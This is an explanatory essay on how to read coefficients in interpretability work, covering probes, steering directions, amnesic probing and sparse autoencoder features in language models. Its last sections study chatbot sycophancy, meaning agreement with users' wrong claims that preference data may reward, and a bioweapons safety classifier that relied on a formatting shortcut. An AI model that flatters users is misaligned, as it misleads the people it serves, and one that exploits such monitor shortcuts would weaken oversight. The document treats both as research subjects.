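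| No | Yes | 0.4 and 0.9 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear head with coefficients of +100 and +100 and an intercept of −125 also identifies every bird correctly. Its coefficients suggest that black wings always count in favour of species A, but they count against it when the bird also has a yellow belly. This interaction doesn't show in the coefficients because the encoder gives lower scores to birds with both features.

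If a person corrected the scores to their true values of 0 and 1, the model would do worse, and the head would get three of the four cases wrong. A head with a term for the pair could use the true values directly. Its logit would be −5 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 20x₁x₂, and the last coefficient would show that each concept reduces the other's effect on the logit.

Parisini and colleagues identify an overly simple head as one cause of leakage, but a more flexible head does not remove the other causes. It can still use any extra information in the scores, and may be able to extract information that a linear head could not.

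### Pairs and curves

The pairwise regression in *IDEA*, for example, is more flexible than a linear head and still readable, but its coefficients take some care to interpret. In a credit example from He and colleagues, stable employment has a coefficient of 1.82, and its pair with an acceptable debt ratio has a coefficient of 0.62. Ignoring other pairs, stable employment adds 1.82 to the logit if the debt ratio is unacceptable and 2.44 if it is acceptable. A factor's own coefficient is its effect when all the other factors are absent, and such cases may be rare.

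For this reason, He and colleagues also report an average marginal effect, the average change in probability from switching a factor on, over all combinations of the other factors. In the company's two-feature head, a pathogen mention lowers the probability by 7 percentage points without a request for instructions and raises it by 76 with one. The average marginal effect is +34 points, although the feature's own coefficient in the pairwise formula is −1. This average treats both situations as equally common. If only 20% of messages included a request for instructions, weighting by frequency would give an average of about 9 points.

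The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while the 112 bird concepts form 6,216, and each pair has a separate coefficient for each of the 200 species. He and colleagues penalise only the pairwise terms, which sets many of them to zero without shrinking the coefficients of single factors.

Another option is an additive model, which replaces each coefficient with a curve:

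z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A linear model is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that additive models have been particularly successful with large sets of medical records, where they can show how risk changes with a continuous variable such as age. If an illness is most dangerous for infants and the elderly, a linear model might give age a coefficient near zero, while an additive model would show a curve that is high at both ends.

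SHAP and integrated gradients also agree on additive models if both use the same baseline, because the features don't interact. Each method gives a feature the height of its curve at the input minus its height at the baseline. The gradient at the input can still mislead, because a curve may be flat there and steep elsewhere.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that additive models can also give importance to suppressors, which are unrelated to the label. In the blood-pressure example, an additive model would still have a falling curve for age. The paper also extends the pattern conversion from straight lines to curves.

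*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses an additive head to reduce leakage. The head is a single Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) layer, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Each concept has one curve per class, made of straight segments joined at fixed points. For sports news, the curve for "athletic performance" rises with the concept score and then levels off.

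On news articles with images, replacing a linear head with the KAN head left accuracy at about 98%. The typical error of the concept scores fell by 51%, from 0.220 to 0.107, and the measured leakage of label information fell by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. A separate training penalty on leakage reduced it by 73%. Of the four concept models compared, only the one with both changes consistently became more accurate as people corrected its concept scores.

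Moreau and colleagues conclude that the flexible head removes the pressure on the encoder to put extra information in the scores. The ablation supports this, but it covers only one dataset and one model size. Another possible explanation is that a linear head encourages exaggerated scores because doubling a score doubles its effect on the logit, while a curve that levels off limits that effect.

The KAN head is also harder to read than a short list of coefficients, because with 195 concepts and four news categories it has 780 curves, one for each pair of concept and category. It would not help with the birds that have exactly one of two concepts, because a single layer of curves cannot represent an interaction. With yes-or-no features it has no advantage over a linear head, since a straight line can pass through any two points.

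## Probes on activations and what the host model uses

The activations that a linear probe reads have no names, so a reader can't tell what each coefficient refers to, as they could with named features. Researchers therefore often interpret a probe's weights together, as a direction in activation space, and assume that the network represents the concept along that direction. Recent measurements show that the network's direction for the concept can be far from the probe's. Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

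### Rotating the axes

Suppose a probe has weights of 1 and 1 on two activations. An input with the values 3 and 1 gets a logit of 4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the input's coordinates to 2.83 and −1.41 and the probe's weights to 1.41 and 0, but the logit is still 4.

If a matrix Q rotates the activations h, rotating the weights w the same way leaves every logit unchanged, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. A ridge penalty does not favour either set of axes, since the squared weights add up to 2 in both versions, but a lasso penalty does, because the absolute values add up to 2 in one version and 1.41 in the other. A single weight is therefore meaningful only if the network's own axes are special in some way.

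The coordinate axes in a network's MLP layers are special by design, because each unit applies a non-linear function to its own number. Researchers more often apply probes to the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. No such function acts on the residual stream's individual coordinates, so researchers have commonly assumed that its axes are arbitrary.

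De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this assumption on 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. For each target, such as people's ratings of how pleasant a word is, they picked the single coordinate of the residual stream that correlated best with it on some examples, then measured the correlation on others. They repeated the test after rotating the axes at random.

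| Target | Correlation with random axes | Correlation with the model's own axes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another model | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Brain scans of people reading, one experiment | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Brain scans of people reading, another experiment | 0.052 | 0.071 |

For linguistic features, the average advantage of the model's own axes ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how people perceive a word's meaning through the senses. These differences are small but very consistent, as every model did better with its own axes in the three comparisons in the table. But a rotation optimised for the targets did much better than the model's own axes, so de Varda and colleagues call those axes "partially canonical". Most of the advantage seems to come from training. In one family of models, it averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014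 afterwards.

De Varda and colleagues also trained ridge regressions to predict the linguistic features. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates than after random rotations, so a large weight on one coordinate can reflect more than the choice of axes. They further claim that a model reads each feature from a small subset of units, but the weights come from regressions the researchers trained, so they don't show which units the model reads.

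### Other ways to read a direction

The logit lens is one way to interpret a probe without relying on its axes. It multiplies a vector by the matrix that a language model uses to convert its final activations into a score for each possible next token. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this on probes that predict which parts of a model's reasoning are important. The highest-scoring tokens formed no meaningful group for any model, dataset or layer. For one layer, they included "accommodating", "imaginative" and "_plugins".

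The paper suggests that the probes do not use directions with an obvious meaning in words. But the logit lens may be the wrong tool for interpreting a probe's weights. It shows which words a vector would promote if the network added that vector to its activations, while a probe's weights are used to detect something in those activations.

Each sparse autoencoder feature has one vector that detects it and another that the autoencoder adds back when the feature is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the detecting vectors with the model's input tokens and the added vectors with its output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detecting vectors matched coherent groups of words mainly in early layers, while the added vectors did so mainly in late layers.

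They then checked the added vectors by switching features off. Removing a feature with a coherent word list changed the logit of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. The median was 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of similar strength. They tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller. Only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models had a coherent list of output words, so most can't be interpreted this way.

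Leask and Al Moubayed instead describe a probe using examples. They rewrite its direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations from the model, while keeping its performance on the task. For instance, if text A has activations of (3, 1) and text B has activations of (1, 2), a probe with weights of (2, −1) is A minus B. The probe gives a new text a positive score if the text's activations have a larger dot product with A's than with B's. A person can read both texts, whereas the weights 2 and −1 have no obvious meaning.

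Rotating the axes changes the activations of A and B, but the probe is still A minus B. Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by affine transformations, a wider class of changes that also includes shifting and stretching the space. Probes trained on a base model sometimes work poorly after fine-tuning, and in some cases Leask and Al Moubayed attribute part of this to these simple transformations. A reader of the ten examples still has to work out which of their many properties matter, and an example with a negative weight may be there only to cancel noise.

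### The best separator and the difference of means

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the common assumption that a probe's direction approximates the difference between the average activations of two classes. This holds if the noise within each class is equally large in every direction. Otherwise, the direction that best separates the classes can be quite different.

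Suppose one activation averages 2 higher in the positive class and another averages 1 higher. Within each class, both activations have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio 2 to −1. The second activation has a negative weight even though it is higher in the positive class, because subtracting it cancels much of the noise in the first. This classifier has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for one that uses the mean difference (2, 1) as its weights.

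The classifier's pattern, meaning the covariance of each activation with its logit, nevertheless points along the mean difference. To see why, let Δ be the difference between the class means, S the covariance matrix within each class, and π the share of positive examples. The best separating direction, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, is

w = S⁻¹Δ

Across both classes together, the gap between the means adds variance along Δ, so the full covariance matrix is

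Σ = S + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ

Multiplying the weights by this matrix gives the pattern:

Σw = SS⁻¹Δ + π(1 − π)Δ(ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ) = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ]Δ

The expression in square brackets is a number, so the pattern is a multiple of Δ. In the example with classes of equal size, that number is 2.25 and the pattern is (4.5, 2.25), which has the same direction as (2, 1).

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how far apart these directions are in real language models. They recorded a model's activations as it reasoned step by step, then inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained 150 probes, all penalised logistic regressions, to distinguish the activations that led to the right answer from those that did not. The probes covered 25 tasks and three layers each of Llama-3.1-8B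 and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Median cosine similarity | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights of the two least similar versions of a probe | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns of the two least similar versions of a probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The weights were therefore typically more than 70 degrees from the pattern. They were still related to it, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

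The pattern matches the mean difference partly because of how the probe is trained. Without a penalty, logistic regression makes the predicted probabilities covary with each activation exactly as the labels do. The pattern uses logits instead of probabilities, but the result should be similar. The large gap between the weights and the pattern is more informative than this match.

The last two rows compare five versions of each probe, each trained on four fifths of the questions. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so the weights would probably vary more between fully separate samples. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies networks that solve puzzles, found a similar problem on mazes, where several probes reached 78–85% accuracy but their directions were unstable.

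The mean difference can also mislead, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) modified prompts in several ways to find separate directions for concepts such as evaluation and risk. The mean differences were nearly the same for all the concepts, because they mostly reflected whether the prompt had been modified at all. Trained probes gave almost perpendicular directions, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B, and the paper concludes that the probes revealed structure that subtracting means would miss.

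That may be right, but perpendicular weights are weak evidence for it, since unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The probes for Llama-4-Scout were less accurate, but their weights were still nearly perpendicular.

A better remedy is to make the two sets of examples differ only in the concept. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) showed an image model the same 64 birds against both land and water, so the mean difference in activations isolated the background. When they trained the model not to depend on the background, using this difference worked better than using the probes they tried.

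### Detecting a concept and changing it

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers best. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment. Their directions had the form

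(S + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ takes full account of the correlations between activations, and a very large λ ignores them and gives the mean difference. For the two activations in the earlier example, scaled so that the first weight is always 2, the directions are:

| λ | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best separator) | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.89 |
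| Infinite (mean difference) | 2 | 1 |

For a fair comparison, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strengths so that every push changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia text by the same amount. They measured λ in multiples of the activations' average variance within a class.

Detection worked best with λ around 1 to 3, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with λ = 1 shifted the model toward true answers 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

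For sentiment, the results depended on which texts Sadeghi and Becker used to estimate the directions. When they used longer passages of reviews than they used for steering, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. When they used the same short texts for both, the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, and the direction with λ = 1 had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect.

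In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, spanning ten layers of each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best detectors were. Ties would count toward the 59, but in the six main comparisons the ranges for the best steering directions and the best detectors did not overlap.

Much of the pattern follows from assuming that a push changes behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. The directions near the best detector had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, so most of each push would have had no effect on behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3–1.5 times as hard along these directions for the same side effect, but that was not enough to compensate. Predictions based on this assumption closely matched the shape of the measured steering curves, with correlations of 0.91–1.00, but were too low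 for Gemma.

Detectors sometimes steer well. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward saying "I don't know", the probe's direction increased such answers on uncertain errors by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 30 and 18 for the mean difference. In Llama, the probe's direction increased them by 32 points and the mean difference by 44. All of these directions come from a formula, so the results apply only indirectly to probes trained in the usual way. But the weights of Mehrafarin and Konstas's trained probes were also far from the mean difference, so it would be unsafe to assume that those weights steer well.

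Steering with an averaged direction can also fail. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of its failed activations from the average of its successful ones. Rotating the model's activation toward this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, but the method can't be used to solve new questions because they used the correct answers to decide which activations were successful. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even though one probe per task had separated successful from failed activations with an average AUROC of 0.84.

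### Information a probe can find and information a model uses

Fel and colleagues distinguish the concepts a model encodes from the concepts it relies on. A model that screens job applications may encode an applicant's gender without using it to compute the score. A probe could then predict gender accurately, but its weights would not be evidence that the model discriminates.

Early critics of probing worried that a probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on labels that gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that every occurrence of "dog" might be labeled an adverb.

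| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural probe could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it could learn the real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although it still memorised enough to reach 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. Accuracy and selectivity can also favour different layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on the second, but 5.4 points less selective.

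Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the random labels have drawn criticism. The control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike natural language, and that the best way to solve it is to memorise the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. Activations that make it easy to identify a word also make it easy to look up its random label.

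A control can instead test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might have only estimated an activation's position. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes. The average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.55 for Llama and from 0.80 to 0.53 for Qwen, so the original probes had detected much more than position.

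### Removing information from the model

Control tasks help show whether information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by deleting the information from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from BERT's activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the altered activations. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

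| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
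| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Part of speech clearly mattered, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and losing any 738 would severely damage its predictions.

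Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT. But they tested only six properties, so they were unlikely to detect a correlation unless it was very strong. Their result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, because one clear case is enough to show that a model need not use what a probe can find.

Even this result depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in the experiment above. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word.

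The procedure also shows that one probe's weights reveal little about where information is. It needed 18 rounds to remove information about where phrases start and 11 to remove information about where they end, so much of the information remained after one probe's directions were deleted. Similarly, in the earlier example with two activations, a second classifier can still reach an AUROC of 0.84 after the best classifier's direction, (2, −1), is removed. Removing the mean difference, (2, 1), instead makes the class averages equal, and a linear classifier can then do no better than chance.

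*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated-probe procedure with mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, and LEACE, which also makes the averages equal. In two of three cases, the repeated-probe procedure reduced the model's performance on its main task less than removing random directions did, so those cases gave no evidence that the model used the property. With the two newer methods, removing the property always reduced performance more than removing random directions did.

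Researchers also tested whether the model's performance recovered when they gave it the correct values of the removed property. It recovered better after the newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, which suggests that these methods had removed less unrelated information. But all the methods target information that a linear probe can read, so a later layer might still recover the property non-linearly.

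### Comparing coefficients with real interventions

Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder features because their activity correlates with a behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by steering or removing those features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example of how this can fail. Two activations always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first has a coefficient of 1 and predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first activation alone doesn't change the output.

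Guo and colleagues looked for such failures in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. For each feature, they fitted a regression that predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from the final token's activations along the feature's direction. The coefficient implies how much that log-probability should change if someone moves the activations along that direction. They also computed the gradient of the model's output in that direction.

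They then made small pushes and measured the result. For the features with the largest coefficients, the median effect was only 0.3–0.8% of what the coefficient implied. The gradient predicted the effect almost exactly. Each regression used a single feature, so its coefficient also included the effects of anything that varied with that feature. The coefficients were probably also noisy, since each came from a group of at most eleven prompts, but Guo and colleagues report that sampling noise does not explain the gap.

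Guo and colleagues also switched off individual features completely. Among the cases where this changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time and the coefficient 17–35%. They counted a prediction of no change as an error, so the coefficient's low score doesn't mean that its sign was usually wrong. Many of the features were active only on earlier tokens, which the regressions did not use.

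In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", which it gave a probability of 34.9%. Switching off the feature that a discovery method had ranked first hardly changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but their broader comparison agrees with it. For every model and task, switching off the features they selected using gradients (up to ten per task) had a larger average effect on new prompts than switching off features selected by their coefficients.

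Gradients reliably predict the effect of a push only when the push is fairly small. They predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features when the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features, so anyone planning a push that large would have to measure its effect directly.

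## What reading coefficients has uncovered in practice

Researchers have found flaws in their data and models by reading coefficients. In the best cases, they treated a surprising coefficient as a lead and tested it another way.

### A shortcut in a safety classifier

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. Some used sparse autoencoder features with a lasso penalty, and others used a language model's raw activations with a ridge penalty. The training prompts were synthetic.

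The feature classifiers often had a large negative coefficient, which counts toward "harmless", on a feature that is active when a prompt specifies academic formatting. Formatting has little to do with whether a request is dangerous, so Bricken and colleagues checked where the feature was active. In three synthetic datasets it was active in 10–15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. The coefficient therefore reflected a real pattern in the training data, but the pattern probably came from how the prompts were generated.

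They then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but not on a separate "human" dataset. The synthetic test sets probably shared the training set's flaw, so the drop on them may not mean that the feature is valuable. The result on the human dataset is a better guide to whether the feature helps with real prompts.

Changing the text of prompts confirmed that the feature classifier relied on this pattern. It also showed that the raw-activation classifier did too, although that classifier has no coefficient labelled "formatting". Text changes suggested by the raw-activation classifier's largest individual coefficients had much less effect on either classifier.

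The feature coefficients may not capture all the information about harmfulness in the activations. Bricken and colleagues trained another classifier on only the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as the others. They did not investigate why, and they describe all this work as preliminary.

### Whether simpler methods find the same shortcuts

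Bricken and colleagues thought autoencoder features were particularly well suited to finding such shortcuts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* as part of a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. One task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single autoencoder feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, yet it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

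They also found this shortcut without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that its output was highest on punctuation. This method uses the probe's whole direction. Bricken and colleagues had instead looked at individual coordinates of the raw activations, so their comparison probably understated what a raw probe can reveal.

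A second dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder feature was active on ungrammatical text, and many sentences where it didn't match the label looked mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. Again, they later found that logistic regression could pick out mislabelled sentences too.

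The single feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate across all sentences when the language models' votes served as the correct answers, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. This makes it useful for finding labelling errors, but not a better grammar classifier.

Autoencoder features rarely improved accuracy. Probes that used features from the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Bricken and colleagues had reported that probes did slightly better with autoencoder features than with raw activations when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also combine information from all tokens. They did not have the Anthropic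 dataset that Bricken and colleagues used, so they could not check whether it was one of the few on which autoencoder features improve accuracy.

They also found that feature labels could be misleading. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, for mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A reader could easily have misread its coefficient as evidence that a classifier recognises living rooms in any language.

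Kantamneni and colleagues still see an advantage in features, because features can split a probe's output into separate reasons, while examining where the whole probe is most active reveals only its most prominent pattern. Features may also be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) planted unusual correlations in a dataset and searched for pairs of features that occurred together. The search recovered the correlations, while a language model given the same job found them unreliably and could fail when the dataset was shuffled. A logistic regression probe could not have done this search alone, since it needs a label to predict.

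When the label is known, a probe usually detects a concept better than an autoencoder feature does. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested both on artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression averaged an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.) An autoencoder feature can therefore be an imperfect measure of a concept even when the concept is a single direction in the activations.

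### Features that do not reappear

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites earlier research in which only about 30% of an autoencoder's features recurred when it was trained again from a different random seed. It also cites a finding that random features matched trained ones on several benchmarks, including automatic labelling and probing with a few features. A plausible label and an accurate classifier are therefore weak evidence that the host model itself uses a feature.

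Good benchmark scores don't guarantee reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens nearly matched the larger run on reconstruction and single-feature probing. But only 2% of its features closely matched features of the larger run, compared with 29% when training used 50 million tokens.

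Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features with the largest measured effects can be the least reproducible. They ranked features by how much switching each one off worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

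The cause is a few extremely large activations, which can put 70–99.9% of all variance along one direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0). An autoencoder could reproduce a signal of size 1 along it with a single feature in that direction, or with two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of about 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. Many autoencoders limit how many features are active but not how strongly, so training does little to favor the single feature, and different runs produce different combinations.

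Switching off one of the two features leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which adds an error of 0.67 in an unrelated direction. The feature then looks important because removing it damages the reconstruction, even if it does not represent a meaningful concept. Delisle and Tan found that errors outside the dominant direction accounted for 88–100% of the damage from switching off top features in four models.

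A penalty on the total activation would favour the single feature, since its activation is 1 while the pair's activations add up to 1.67. In all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested using autoencoders with such a penalty, 95–100% of the top 50 features recurred. For other autoencoders, they removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Ranking only the features that were not partly aligned with the dominant direction worked about as well and required no retraining.

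The problem does not affect every model. In Gemma-2-9B, the main model in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, 92% of the top features recurred without any correction. Delisle and Tan's ranking also measures effects on the language model rather than on a classifier. Removing the dominant direction changed the average accuracy of small probes by less than one percentage point, so a researcher could not have detected the problem from a probe's accuracy.

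Delisle and Tan also found that important features were slightly more reproducible overall. The reversal affected mainly the very top of the ranking, where people usually look. The overall trend seems consistent with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text.

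Anthropic's discovery of the formatting shortcut is fairly safe from these objections. Lasso chooses somewhat arbitrarily among similar features, and another autoencoder might not have had the same formatting feature. But the raw-activation classifier, which used no autoencoder, also relied on formatting.

### Whether people reward agreement

Coefficients have also shaped the debate about why chatbots are sycophantic. Companies train chatbots partly on comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 such comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 answered 24 questions about each pair, such as which response was more truthful and which agreed better with the user's stated beliefs. Each answer became a feature with a value of +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie.

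A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). No feature changed the probability that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though people were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

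Sharma and colleagues took precautions against misreading the coefficients. Agreement with stated and implied beliefs overlapped, which made their separate coefficients unreliable, so they reported only the combined effect. They also refitted the model leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and again with individual features removed. Agreement with beliefs stayed near the top each time, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher.

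The small coefficients in this model need more careful interpretation. The Bayesian regression used a prior that pulls coefficients toward zero, much as a lasso penalty does. If features are uncorrelated and their effects are weak, this prior lowers a coefficient by roughly 0.05 when the two responses differ on that feature in half the comparisons, but by about 0.27 when they differ in only a tenth. The largest reported effect, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a coefficient of 0.24. A feature that rarely differs between responses could therefore matter as much as belief matching and still have a coefficient near zero.

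The coefficient on belief matching also combines agreement with users who are right and agreement with users who are wrong, and only the second is sycophancy. Including truthfulness as a feature should help separate the two. But GPT-4 must have misjudged truthfulness in some cases, so the coefficient on belief matching could include part of the effect of truthfulness.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed this by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. They covered HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of an open website) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). For each comparison, they checked whether the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the other. The table shows the share of preferred responses that were more agreeable minus the share that were less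 agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 coefficient, fairly well, but it doesn't fit Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid claims. Some of these differences could also be due to chance. The table includes only categories with more than 100 comparisons, but one barely above that size would have a standard error of up to about 8 points.

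Whether the preference for agreeable responses is "weak" depends on the comparison. In HH-RLHF, the two responses were equally agreeable in 39.6% of pairs. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, an effect similar in size to the largest in the 2023 regression. The studies' estimates of the preference's strength therefore differ less than their interpretations of it.

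The two studies also measure different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not adjust for other qualities, so agreeable responses may have won partly because they were clearer or more informative. The 2023 regression adjusted for other qualities but did not separate valid claims from invalid ones. A regression with separate coefficients for agreeing with valid and invalid claims would test the sycophancy explanation more directly.

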